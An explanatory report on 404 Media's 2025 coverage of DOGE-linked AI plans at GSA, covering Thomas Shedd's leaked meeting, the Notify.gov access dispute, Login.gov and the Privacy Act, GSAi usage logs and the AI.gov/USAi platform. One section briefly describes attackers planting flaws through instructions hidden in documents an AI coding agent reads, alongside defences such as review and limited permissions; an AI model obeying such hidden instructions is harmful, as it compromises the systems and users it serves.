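# 404 Media's reporting on AI adoption in the US government under DOGE

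## What 404 Media reported and how it obtained the material

In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media published a series of stories about plans by allies of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to spread artificial intelligence through the US federal government. President Trump created DOGE, a cost-cutting initiative first led by Elon Musk, by executive order in January 2025. Much of the reporting concerned Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who had just taken over a unit of government programmers. 404 Media obtained a recording of Shedd telling those programmers what he wanted from them. Its reporters also saw internal messages and found unfinished government code that anyone could read online. Other outlets, notably WIRED and the New York Times, reported parts of the same story, in some cases first.

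### The outlet, the agency and Thomas Shedd

Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox founded 404 Media in August 2023 and own the company. All four came from Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Koebler quit a few months after Vice declared bankruptcy, according to the journalism magazine CJR. In their founding statement, they promised to file "a lot of FOIA requests". The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records.

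DOGE's founding order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), gave it the task of "modernizing Federal technology and software". The order put DOGE inside what had been the US Digital Service, a team that helped agencies improve their technology.

Shedd worked at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, contracts and shared technology. GSA had about 12,000 employees and was little known to the public, but most of the government buys things through it. The procurement scholar Steven Schooner called it "a choke point for all agencies" in *Two of Elon Musk's top DOGE hires are a married couple* (2025), by Tau, Goodman and colleagues at the Associated Press.

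GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS) builds digital products for the whole government and helps other agencies with theirs. GSA (2025) announced Shedd as its director on 24 January, four days after Trump signed the DOGE order, and described him as a mechanical engineer who had spent eight years at Tesla working on software for vehicle and battery factories. In the financial disclosure that ProPublica published as *Thomas Shedd*, he listed himself as a software integration manager at Tesla until January 2025. The same appointment made him deputy commissioner of GSA's purchasing arm, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *GSA announces new FAS, TTS leadership* (2025).

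One team inside TTS, 18F, had around 90 staff and helped agencies build software. GSA eliminated it under Shedd, who emailed staff at 1am on Saturday 1 March that the agency had deemed the team "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). Shedd ran TTS until February 2026, when GSA made him a senior adviser on fraud prevention, a move it announced in *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*.

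### The main stories of 2025

Most of 404 Media's reporting on AI in government that year appeared in five stories. The first, *Things Are Going to Get Intense*, covered a meeting that Shedd held with TTS staff. He talked about AI coding agents, which write and change software with little step-by-step human direction, and about Login.gov, which the public uses to sign in to many federal websites. *Musk Ally Demands Admin Access to System*, published two weeks later, was more about personal data than AI. It reported that Shedd wanted full control of Notify.gov, a service agencies use to text the public.

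In June, 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* described AI.gov, a planned platform with a chatbot and an API that would connect agencies' own software to AI models. The last two articles, *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* and *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, covered chatbots that departments were already making available to their staff.

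| Date (2025) | Subject | Main source | What the story established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Shedd's meeting with TTS | Audio of the full meeting; one anonymous employee | What Shedd told staff about coding agents, contracts and Login.gov, and how some of them objected |
| 18 February | Notify.gov | Internal Slack message | A worker announced their resignation over Shedd's request for full access |
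| June | AI.gov | Public GSA code on GitHub; a test website | TTS was building a government-wide AI platform and aimed to launch it on 4 July |
| 9 September | ChatGPT at the health department | All-staff email | The department opened ChatGPT to all its employees and set rules for the data they could enter |
| 9 December | GenAI.mil at the Pentagon | An official's video on X; press releases | The Pentagon announced a chatbot that uses Google's Gemini |

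### How much each kind of source can prove

The recording is the most reliable of these materials. It covers the whole meeting, so 404 Media could print Shedd's answers alongside the questions without relying on an employee's memory of the wording. The Associated Press also obtained a transcript of the February meeting, which Tau and colleagues used to report that Shedd wanted to gather all government contracts in one database. This matches what 404 Media heard on the recording.

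The recording captures Shedd describing his plans, but it can't show whether anyone carried them out. More than two months after the meeting, Tau and colleagues still found it unclear whether Shedd had got his database. The published account also doesn't identify the employee who raised the sharpest objection, that one of Shedd's ideas was illegal, because a facilitator read the question aloud on the employee's behalf.

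In February, 404 Media quoted one employee on the staff's reaction, granting them anonymity because, it said, the administration had targeted people who speak out. The employee called the reaction across 18F and TTS "pretty unanimously negative", though one person can only estimate what everyone else thinks. 404 Media's June story was less precise about the source, attributing the same words to "government employees we spoke to at the time" rather than to one person. The reporters may well have interviewed others.

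The same employee predicted that the administration would poach the programmers it wanted and that "most of the organization will wither away." Less than four weeks later 18F was gone, which makes the source look well informed but doesn't confirm the motive. In a transcript that Tau and colleagues cited, Shedd said the team was cut because its work was not cost-effective. TTS as a whole survived.

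The Notify.gov story was based on a message that a GSA worker posted to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat program. 404 Media described the message as "seen by" the outlet, so readers had to trust its reporters that the text was genuine. The worker explained in some detail what "admin/root access" would let Shedd see and download, which makes the message good evidence of what the worker believed and why they quit. But it gives only one side of a dispute and can't show why Shedd wanted the access.

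Nextgov/FCW was able to check this report. Its reporters viewed an internal message from the same engineer, and Government Executive published their account as *Longtime GSA employee quits rather than give Musk ally access to Notify.gov* (2025). GSA's acting press secretary, Will Powell, told them that Shedd did not have access at the time and was working with officials to follow agency policy "before he is granted access". Powell's statement comes close to confirming that Shedd had asked for access.

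In September, 404 Media saw an email with the subject line "AI Deployment" that the health department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, had sent to every employee. An email sent that widely is harder to dispute, because so many recipients could expose a fake. It is solid evidence of what the department told its staff to do, but much weaker evidence for the department's assurances about security, which an outsider could not test by reading them. It also does not show how many employees went on to use ChatGPT. *HHS turns on ChatGPT across the department, citing admin burden* (Buntz, 2025) covered the rollout on the same day but said employees "reportedly" heard of it by email, so it adds little confirmation.

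404 Media needed no inside source for the AI.gov story because GSA had itself posted the code publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Although the headline used the word "leaking", 404 Media read what was in public view, followed a link to an early version of the website and pointed readers to an archived copy. An earlier 404 Media story, *GitHub Is Showing the Trump Administration Scrubbing Government Web Pages*, also used public files, in that case 18F's, to follow staff as they deleted material on diversity.

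Any reader can inspect code like this directly, which is an advantage over a leaked message. But programmers write a lot of code for products that change or never launch, and a launch date in a repository is only a target. 404 Media considered whether the website's text might be generic filler, and argued that it was not because the wording appeared on no other site. That is a fair reason to think somebody wrote it for this project, but it doesn't show whether anyone senior had approved the project. The public also had little time to check the original page. It went offline shortly after another outlet, The Register, asked about it, according to Techzine's *Trump administration's AI plans leaked via GitHub*. The archived copy became much more important once readers could no longer check the original.

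By December, 404 Media could report from public material. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a video on X, and the outlet worked from the video and from press releases. The video is evidence of what Hegseth promised but not of how the product worked, and 404 Media wrote only that it "appears to be" a custom interface for Gemini. The launch itself is not in doubt, because Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reported a 9 December memorandum in which Hegseth told the department about it.

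### Tips, silence and a rejected records request

404 Media openly asked for leaks. In a box in its story on the meeting, it invited current and former workers at 18F, TTS and GSA to contact Koebler, Cox or Maiberg on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, "using a non-work device". The advice is sensible because employers can monitor the phones and laptops they issue. The Notify.gov story carried a similar appeal for anyone who knew more about TTS, GSA or DOGE. 404 Media did not say in its story on the meeting who had supplied the recording.

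GSA did not immediately respond to 404 Media's requests for comment on the meeting in February or on AI.gov in June, so both stories ran without the agency's side. This does not rule out a reply after publication, and a lack of response is not an admission. Shedd and GSA also did not answer a New York Times request for comment on the meeting, according to The Daily Beast. For the Notify.gov story, Nextgov/FCW carried the agency's side.

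Koebler also filed a public records request with GSA through MuckRock, a website that helps people make such requests and publishes the correspondence. In *AI Document (General Services Administration)*, Koebler (2025) asked for an "AI Strategy Document" that Shedd had told TTS employees about in the meeting on 3 February. The passages 404 Media quoted from the recording do not include that phrase, so a reader of the original story would not have known that the document existed.

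Koebler asked for a reply within the 20 business days set by law and said he would make the document public. GSA numbered the request 2025-FOI-00709, sent him a response letter and eventually marked the case "Closed". MuckRock lists the request as rejected. The document would have answered questions that the recording leaves open if it listed the AI projects Shedd meant to pursue and their order.

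Records from DOGE itself looked likely to be even harder to get. On 5 February, the day after the story about the meeting, 404 Media's *DOGE Employees Ordered to Stop Using Slack* quoted two internal messages. One asked staff to stay off Slack while lawyers worked out how to move records to a new part of the Executive Office of the President. The other explained that the former US Digital Service was splitting from the Office of Management and Budget, which wanted no new Slack messages in the meantime. Its writer expected the pause to be temporary.

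The move mattered because it could exempt DOGE's records from FOIA. The law generally covered the Digital Service's records while it reported through the budget office. DOGE now maintained that it reported to the White House chief of staff, whose records FOIA generally does not cover. Jason R. Baron, a former director of litigation at the National Archives, described the change in CJR (2025) as a shift from the Federal Records Act to the Presidential Records Act.

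404 Media also wrote that DOGE was "actively taking steps" to keep its records out of FOIA's reach. This is an inference, since neither message, as quoted, mentions FOIA, and CJR called the reasons for the order unclear. If DOGE was right that it was exempt from FOIA, the legal consequence would be the same whatever the motive, but at least one judge doubted that it was exempt. In a lawsuit by the group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Judge Christopher Cooper found that DOGE's founding order suggested it was exercising "substantial independent authority", which would undermine its claim to be exempt. He also ordered DOGE to process 1,000 pages a month for the group, the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported. GSA did not claim to be exempt when it handled Koebler's request.

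### Who reported what first

404 Media acknowledged that WIRED and the New York Times had already reported aspects of Shedd's meeting, but it added the full audio and long verbatim quotations. 404 Media was first to report on Notify.gov, and both Government Executive and Tau and colleagues credited it. Several outlets covered AI.gov in June. Senators who wrote to the government about the platform cited a 10 June report in The Verge in their letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz published.

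WIRED broke the story of GSAi, the chatbot that GSA developed for its own staff. Mezha's *Elon Musk's DOGE is working on a GSAi chatbot* (2025) attributed the news to WIRED on 7 February, and Fortune (2025) still relied on WIRED's reporting in March. 404 Media seems not to have run its own GSAi story. None of the headlines that its *Archive* lists for 4 to 7 February is about the chatbot, and neither are any that 404 Media lists for the following week. None of the eight posts under the site's *DOGE* tag is about it either, although the tag is incomplete, since it omits the story about Shedd's meeting.

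## The plans in the leaked February 2025 meeting and the employees' objections

Shedd met TTS staff on Monday 3 February 2025, ten days after GSA announced his appointment. The mood was already tense. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui (2025) reported in the Washington Post that he and a group of unidentified people in their twenties had spent the days before the meeting asking employees about their accomplishments and reviewing their work. Shedd wanted GSA to run like a "startup software company", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff 'AI-First' Is the Future of Key Government Agency*.

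He described four projects, all still early ideas. TTS would offer AI coding agents to every agency and gather government contracts in one place for analysis. It would connect Login.gov to data held by agencies such as the Social Security Administration. It would also automate enough work to keep programs running as the workforce shrank.

### Coding agents and the security objection

Shedd spoke of "making AI coding agents available for all agencies", and 404 Media wrote that the agents would produce software for many agencies. In principle, an agency with few programmers could then repair an old system without hiring a contractor.

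An anonymous employee told 404 Media that the agents could introduce security flaws by accident, or that somebody could exploit the AI to plant hidden ones. Human programmers also introduce flaws by accident, so the added risk depends on whether agents make more of them, or make them faster than anyone can check. An attacker might plant a flaw by hiding instructions in a document or shared code that the agent reads. If every agency used the same agent, one successful attack could affect a lot of government software.

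The obvious safeguard is code review, in which a second programmer reads each change before it goes live, usually with automated tests and security scanners. This should catch many accidental flaws, but it is weaker against planted ones, which an attacker will try to disguise as ordinary code. Limiting the agent's permissions helps more in that case. An agent that can propose changes but can't publish them or access live data will do less damage if someone takes control of it.

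Shedd mentioned none of these safeguards in the passage about agents that 404 Media quoted, but he was listing ideas, not presenting a design. The employee raised the security objection with 404 Media, so there is no reply from Shedd. The risk was real, but nobody could yet say how well TTS would control it.

Review also takes people, and GSA was about to lose many of them. The GSA Office of Inspector General found in *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) that the agency's central IT office lost 40% of its staff in 2025. GSA had promised to fix security weaknesses in its robotic process automation program, which uses software bots for repetitive tasks, but it asked for another year to finish, citing the loss of personnel. The bots are much simpler than coding agents, yet GSA evidently no longer had the staff to fix them.

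TTS doesn't seem to have delivered the agents as Shedd described them. He told the GSA Office of Inspector General that in fiscal year 2026 TTS would concentrate on five priority programs, none of them a coding agent, and two internal projects. GSA did give its own employees GSAi, a chatbot that can write code, but this falls well short of an agent that changes software for every agency.

### The contract store and Musk's business interests

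Shedd's quoted remarks don't support 404 Media's statement that the coding agents would be "trained in part on existing government contracts". He gave the agents as one example of a project, then moved on to another, "a centralized place to put contracts" where GSA could analyse them. The article probably conflated the two projects, since contracts mostly contain legal terms and prices and would be odd training material for a programming tool.

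GSA buys on behalf of much of the government, so it had an ordinary reason to want the contracts in one place. Staff could then look for agencies that paid different prices for the same product or bought it twice.

The anonymous employee saw a conflict of interest because Musk's companies hold federal contracts. SpaceX alone had received about $21 billion since 2002, according to a Los Angeles Times figure cited in AlterNet's *Leaked audio*. An ally of Musk with access to the data store might learn what rivals charge, or design an analysis that marked their contracts for cancellation. Nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that Shedd intended either, and the published accounts contain no answer from him, but a conflict of interest exists even if no one abuses it. The usual remedy, keeping people with a stake away from the data and the decisions, would have applied whether or not GSA used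 AI.

In June, 404 Media reported that employees also worried AI might suggest canceling critical contracts. A contract's text often doesn't show how much an agency depends on it, so an AI model that sees only the text could mistake an essential service for waste. Someone who knows the program would have to check each suggestion, which would reduce the savings in staff time.

### Login.gov and the Privacy Act

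Many government services must verify that users are who they claim to be. Login.gov does this by collecting details such as a user's name, date of birth and Social Security number, plus images of an identity document, and checking them against outside records. The government holds a lot of data that could confirm a person's identity but has mostly relied on credit bureaus, according to Government Executive's *Login.gov to add passports as identity proofing option* (2025).

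Shedd told staff that Login.gov, though part of the government, "can't access government information on individuals". He proposed that agencies holding such information offer secure APIs, which Login.gov could use to "further identify individuals and detect and prevent fraud". He admitted that this would not be easy and said only an internal team could do it.

An employee objected that the Privacy Act forbids agencies from sharing personal information without consent, and called the work an "illegal task". Shedd replied that users would give their consent. According to 404 Media, he said the government should "try to get consent" but that "we should still push forward and see what we can do."

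The Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written request or prior written consent. It covers any "system of records", meaning a group of records that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier. The statute, reproduced in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Privacy Act*, applies to disclosure "by any means of communication", including disclosure to another agency. It therefore covers sharing records through an API, and sharing them between Login.gov and Social Security, even though both belong to the federal government.

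The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists twelve exceptions to the rule. One allows employees to see records they need for their work, but only inside the agency that maintains them, so Social Security could not use it to share its files with GSA. Other exceptions cover FOIA releases and disclosures to the Census Bureau.

Shedd's best chance was the exception for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. *Privacy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, explains that an agency must publish any new use for comment 30 days before starting it. Social Security could plausibly argue that confirming someone's name and number is compatible with the reason it keeps them, but a general search of its files for fraud would be harder to justify.

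The employee was therefore right about the basic rule but went too far in calling the task illegal, because consent or a properly published routine use could have made it lawful. Shedd was right that consent could solve the problem, but trying to get it was not enough. If users refused and no exception applied, going ahead would have broken the law. By "push forward", Shedd could have meant going ahead without consent or continuing to look for a lawful design, and the recording doesn't make clear which.

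Consent also has a practical weakness. The law requires it from the person whose record it is, but Login.gov runs the check because it doesn't yet know who is at the keyboard. An impostor with a stolen Social Security number could click "agree". The impostor would learn much less if Social Security answered only whether the details matched instead of sending back the record itself.

Two weeks after its first story, 404 Media described the plan as turning Login.gov into "an information sharing platform across government agencies". In his quoted remarks, Shedd described only Login.gov drawing on other agencies' data. He didn't say that those agencies would get access to one another's files.

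Later evidence supports Shedd's view that better identity checks were needed. In May 2025, GSA reported that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's checks and that it expected the attempts to become far more sophisticated. Cruz Cain (2026) described GSA's report in *Identity Verification*, testimony to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

GSA later built one link of the kind Shedd had proposed. In August 2025 it announced that Login.gov would check passports directly with the State Department, which issues them. The link is fairly narrow. According to GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the user supplies the passport details, and each outside checking service returns a pass or fail result with some technical codes.

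GSA did not include Social Security, Shedd's main example, among the outside services it listed in that assessment in March 2026. The list has the State Department, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and two companies, LexisNexis and Socure. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) had included plans for more data sources to fight fraud. In April 2026 the Treasury added Numident, a Social Security database, to a different anti-fraud system called Do Not Pay, which agencies use to check payments, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Plugs SSA Data into Fraud-Busting Payment Shield* (2026).

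The White House later took up part of Shedd's argument. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, Vought (2026), the White House budget director, complained that agencies often pay vendors to verify facts for which the government may have its own official source. He gave most agencies two years to put Login.gov on all public websites where individuals sign in, or to explain why they couldn't. If the user consents and the law allows it, agencies must also reuse information people have already given Login.gov, for example to fill in forms, but he did not order a connection to Social Security.

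### The dispute over Notify.gov

Two weeks after the meeting, an engineer resigned over Shedd's request for administrator, or "root", access to every component of Notify.gov. Agencies use the system to send text messages, such as reminders to renew Medicaid coverage. The engineer wrote that root access would let Shedd see all the personal information moving through the system and download it "without anybody else receiving a notification". He could also give other people the same access or take it away from the existing team.

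Notify.gov can connect a phone number, which is not very sensitive by itself, to a person's finances. One employee told 404 Media that the system held names, phone numbers and people's status in income-based benefit programs. It also holds email and IP addresses, according to Government Executive, which cited the system's privacy assessment.

The team offered alternatives, including read-only access, which might still have exposed some personal information but would not have let Shedd change the system or give other people access. He kept asking for full access and, according to the engineer, gave no reason. GSA's press secretary, Will Powell, later told 404 Media that access "ensures a detailed understanding of how the systems work" and would help find efficiencies. That explains why Shedd might want to view the system, but not why read-only access would be insufficient.

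The engineer's most serious complaint was about procedure. Federal information security law requires agencies to specify who may use a system and under what conditions, and an official must formally accept the risk. The engineer wrote that the team could have updated the security plan to add Shedd, but had instead been told to skip that process and leave the system out of compliance for the time being. Noah Kunin, a former GSA official, told Government Executive that granting access without a written justification or an updated plan would break the law and count as a security incident.

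Powell's assurance that Shedd would get access only after following GSA's policies is hard to reconcile with the engineer's account, unless GSA changed its position after the resignation. In both accounts, no breach had happened at that point. The dispute still makes the Login.gov objection easier to understand, because staff had seen their new director ask for more access to personal information than they thought he needed. "I'm scared that we'll run out of people who will tell him no", another employee told 404 Media.

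### Automation and the shrinking of TTS

Shedd believed the government could automate much of its work, particularly finance tasks, according to WIRED. 404 Media later wrote that he had suggested replacing many government employees with coding agents. Coding agents write software, so they could replace most of those employees only indirectly, by producing programs that process the invoices or applications the employees used to handle.

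The anonymous employee had predicted that TTS would "wither away", and it soon had far fewer people. GSA sent dismissal notices to about 85 employees of 18F on 1 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025). Musk had posted a few weeks earlier that 18F had been "deleted", although a former employee told the technology news site FedScoop that Shedd had complimented the team. Shedd attributed the decision to "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA in his email to staff, Nextgov/FCW reported.

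Eighty former 18F employees filed a class-action appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment cases. They argued that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that the administration had not followed the rules for layoffs, according to *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE* (Heckman, 2025).

Shedd told the remaining staff in March that TTS would become "at least 50% smaller", FedScoop reported. It would keep only work that was required by law, met the administration's definition of critical or was considered a priority by GSA's leaders. In April GSA warned roughly 130 more TTS employees that it intended to lay them off. It withdrew those warnings in December, after a federal judge ordered GSA and several other agencies to halt layoffs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court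 order* (2025).

The GSA Office of Inspector General found from personnel data that TTS had lost 67% of its staff between 25 January and October 2025. The employee's prediction was right about the scale of the losses but less accurate about how they would happen. "Wither away" suggests a slow decline as people leave, but GSA abolished 18F overnight and set a target for cutting the rest. The employee also expected the administration to poach the best programmers, but there is little evidence that it did. One GSA employee told Nextgov/FCW in December that the teams under threat had "the exact skill sets the administration is now trying to recruit".

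The case for changing TTS was reasonable. Auditors had found weak management there since its early years, and after almost nine years it was again on course to miss its target for covering its costs. In July 2025 they reported that it had broken federal hiring rules. When Shedd left TTS in February 2026, GSA credited him with "drastically reducing operating costs". But the GSA Office of Inspector General warned that such a small staff, combined with the history of weak controls, put TTS at risk of wasting money and giving other agencies worse service.

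Automation had not made up for the lost staff across GSA by then either. The GSA Office of Inspector General said the agency made widespread cuts before it had effective plans for reorganising. About 30% of the chief financial officer's staff took part in a resignation program, and many left before they could hand over their work properly. Tasks for the annual financial audit ran late and some internal financial controls broke down. Shedd had thought this kind of work was the most suitable for automation.

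## The GSAi chatbot and the AI.gov platform

GSA built the GSAi chatbot for its staff, and its documents call it GSA chat. The agency then developed a similar platform for the whole government and opened it about two months after 404 Media found the AI.gov code.

### From pilot to all staff

GSA was already developing the chatbot before Musk's team arrived, as Gizmodo noted in a summary of WIRED's reporting. It was also discussing chatbots with the Treasury and the health department, and working on one with the Education Department. These had not gone live because they were "janky", in one employee's word. WIRED's sources said DOGE then greatly accelerated GSAi's release.

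About 150 GSA workers took part in the February pilot, and around 1,500 had access by early March, according to *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), which also drew on WIRED. Later that month GSA offered the chatbot to all its staff. Its announcement credited staff feedback and concern about the security of commercial AI tools, and did not mention DOGE. GSA had its own reasons for building a chatbot, and DOGE seems mainly to have affected how soon employees got it.

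Users could choose from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, and Meta's Llama 3.2, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. The default was Haiku, the smaller and cheaper of the two Claude models.

An internal memo suggested using GSAi to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarise text and write code, but told staff not to enter personal information or nonpublic federal information, including work products and internal emails. The rule protected data but excluded a lot of the work staff might want help with. For example, they could ask for a summary of a published regulation but not of their own team's unpublished report. The rule also left GSAi with little context to work from, and one employee told WIRED that it was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers".

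### Contracts, layoffs and GSA's reply

WIRED reported that DOGE hoped to eventually use GSAi to analyse contracts and procurement data, which resembles Shedd's plan for a central store of contracts. FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* described anxiety that DOGE might use AI to monitor or replace federal workers. Nolan suggested that GSA could use the chatbot to justify firings, since it might make the remaining employees more productive.

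A GSA official whom FedScoop did not name said that employees were not meant to make official decisions with the tool and that the agency had kept the models separate from its internal knowledge bases. The official also said GSA would judge the chatbot by how many people adopted it, not by how much time or staff it saved.

Because GSAi was separated from internal files, it could not search GSA's contracts by itself, but an employee could still paste one in. By July, contracting officers were using it to review contracts, according to Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head, in FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*. Many contract documents are nonpublic, so either GSA had relaxed the March memo's rule or the officers were reviewing only public text, but Ehikian did not say which.

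The promise to judge the tool by adoption is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers how GSA would assess a chatbot, not how it would decide on layoffs. The timing is better evidence, because GSA had dismissed more than 1,000 people and closed 18F before most of its staff could use GSAi. It can't have based those cuts on the chatbot's results, though it might have based them on hopes for AI in general.

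Ehikian told the same audience in July that measuring efficiency was "not about eliminating workers". But he also described a second phase in which the "slimmed down" GSA would bring in new technology and restructure its workforce. He evidently expected technology to help a smaller agency cope, which is close to what employees feared, even if no chatbot replaced a particular person.

The official confirmed that GSA logged employees' prompts but did not classify the conversations as federal records. GSA could therefore keep the prompts without accepting the duty to preserve them as federal records.

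### How much employees used it

To evaluate the chatbot, GSA analysed user logs from the first five weeks after the full launch, 21 March to 25 April 2025. It then opened an online survey to all employees from 5 May to 2 June, which drew 281 responses, and interviewed six of the respondents.

Logs show that 3,959 employees used the GSAi chatbot at least once, about 35% of an estimated 11,452. GSA excluded 1,661 people from that total because they had accepted its deferred resignation offer. The median user entered six prompts over the whole period. Only 2% of employees used the chatbot at least daily, and another 9% used it weekly.

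Respondents most often named inaccurate content and poor output quality as barriers to using GSAi more, at 33% each. The default model may have contributed to this, because 82% of users never switched models. If Haiku was still the default, most users judged the chatbot without trying the stronger Claude model. The most common drawback, selected by 52%, was that the chatbot did not fit into their existing workflows. This was a predictable result of keeping it away from internal files, a safeguard GSA had cited as reassurance.

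These percentages come from an unrepresentative group. The logs indicate that about 65% of staff never used the chatbot during the five weeks, but only 26% of survey respondents said they had not used it. Daily users made up 14% of respondents. Roughly one in six daily users answered the survey, compared with one in a hundred non-users. People who liked the tool, or at least had opinions about it, were probably more willing to respond. Some employees may also have started using GSAi in May, after the log period ended, but only a very large number of new users could explain the gap.

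The bias affects what GSA could learn about the majority. The 72 non-users who responded had different concerns from the users. Of these, 33 had never tried generative AI, most often because they didn't think AI was useful for their work. The other 39 used a different AI tool. Better answers might win over people who found GSAi inaccurate but would do little for those who see no use for it. GSA reported only the top choices for each group, so readers can't reweight the overall figures to match the workforce.

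The evaluation provides very little evidence about productivity. Users most often named efficiency and time savings as the benefit, but GSA did not time any tasks or compare the output of employees with and without the chatbot. Frequent users were more likely to believe it would make them productive, though they may have used it often because they already believed that. The median user sent six prompts in five weeks, which can't have saved much time. GSA also did not examine whether the chatbot could replace anyone. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, later said his team was still working to quantify the value of chatbots, FedScoop reported.

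GSA's leaders soon reported far higher use. Ehikian said in July that 50% of employees, on average, used GSAi "every single day". FedScoop found it unclear how GSA had calculated this. If the figure measured the same thing as the logs, daily use had grown about 25-fold in under three months. It seems more plausible that GSA used a different definition. In August, Ehikian claimed that more than half of staff used "internal AI tools" daily, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). Those tools could include Google's Gemini. GSA has a dashboard that tracks how often its employees and contractors use Gemini and USAi, so it presumably has the data to settle the question. The logs are much better evidence until GSA explains the 50% figure.

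### What the AI.gov code revealed

In June 404 Media found plans to extend this kind of service to other agencies. A test website advertised "Three powerful AI tools. One integrated platform." One tool was a chatbot, though the site didn't explain what it would do. Another was an API to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. 404 Media also found work in the code on connections to Meta's Llama and to Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies.

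The third tool, Console, would use real-time data to show managers "how your team is working with AI" and which models the team preferred, according to PYMNTS's *Elements of White House AI Action Plan Leaked Online Revealing Some Details* (2025).

The website was on a staging server, where programmers test a product before releasing it. Staging code is good evidence of what a team is building. Programmers had spent time on connections to several AI companies, which suggests more strongly than a slogan would that TTS intended to offer a choice of models. The code could not establish that the companies had agreed to terms or that other agencies wanted the product.

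GSA had already made some of the plan public in its March announcement, where it described its internal tool as having a chat function and an API and said it was working to offer the tool to other agencies. The main new details in 404 Media's reporting were the Console, the AI.gov name, the 4 July target and the wider list of companies.

Later reporting showed that the project was more than a programmer's experiment. FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* found a discussion on GitHub showing that GSA had been hoping since April for formal White House approval to use the AI.gov name. But the platform did not launch on 4 July as planned. The AI.gov address still redirected to the White House website, and GSA had registered another address, usai.gov.

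The AI.gov code had gone offline in June. In July, FedScoop reported that GSA staff were discussing on GitHub how to test Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The public page for that project, the 10x AI Sandbox, disappeared after the story ran. In both cases, the page was removed after reporters took an interest, and outsiders lost one of their few ways to follow the work. Agencies can, however, have sound security reasons for hiding unfinished code.

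### The senators' questions

In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2025), senators asked Shedd, GSA chief information officer David Shive and DOGE director Amy Gleason to provide details of AI.gov within six days. They called the privacy and security of Americans' data "a top priority" and warned that exposed Social Security or passport numbers could lead to identity theft, and that people might avoid government services if they feared for their data. The senators cited DOGE's record on privacy and its reported efforts to build a central database.

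Press accounts of the leaked code did not describe any plan to pool personal information, so the senators were relying largely on what DOGE had done elsewhere. They still had good reason to ask about the API, because an API can send thousands of records to a model without anyone looking at each one, while an employee using a chatbot can decide what to paste in. Whether that is safe depends on where the model runs, what the operator keeps and which records the agency sends, and the test website's promotional text did not make these clear.

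The senators also asked whether AI.gov would replace any federal employees, and whether GSA was using AI to write the platform's code. They asked whether GSA would pay by usage or by the number of users, and what it had done to keep free trials from making it dependent on a vendor.

### From AI.gov to USAi

On 14 August 2025, GSA launched USAi, free for all federal agencies. The three parts described on GSA's *Partnerships* page and in its launch announcement were almost the same as those in 404 Media's and PYMNTS's accounts of the leak.

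| Part | AI.gov, June 2025 | USAi |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | An AI assistant with no clear description of its tasks | Chat with a choice of models, including help with code and document summaries |
| API | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the website; Meta and Amazon Bedrock also in the code | One API for several companies' models |
| Console | Real-time data on how teams use AI and which models they prefer | Usage data, cost tracking and tools for comparing models |
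| Launch | 4 July target | 14 August |

GSA almost certainly released the leaked project under a new name, USAi. TTS worked on both, and GSA's central IT office helped build USAi, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* traces the platform's three parts to the agency's early prototypes, including a chatbot. These prototypes showed that employees wanted conversational tools and APIs, while managers wanted to see how their organisations used AI.

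USAi launched with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a slightly different list of companies from the one in the leak. Washington Technology reported, based on early demonstrations, that GSA had considered up to six more suppliers, including Amazon and xAI. xAI's Grok was not included at launch, although two people had told FedScoop in July that GSA had recently approved it for GSAi.

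USAi also had a testing process that the accounts of the leak do not mention. Before adding a model, GSA checked whether it produced harmful output such as hate speech, measured how well it answered questions and had testers try to break its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. Agencies could consult the results when choosing a model. USAi is therefore partly a place to try products before buying them, which was much less obvious in June.

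The Console is the part of the platform most relevant to fears of monitoring. On its *Console* page, GSA promises "visibility into user telemetry and adoption". Telemetry is data that software records about its use. In an interview with FedTech (2025), Whitman described a view of which parts of an agency were using AI and for what kinds of task. That suggests group totals, which would help an agency find out whether a tool is worth paying for. It does not rule out a view of individual employees, and managers could use the same system to press people to adopt AI.

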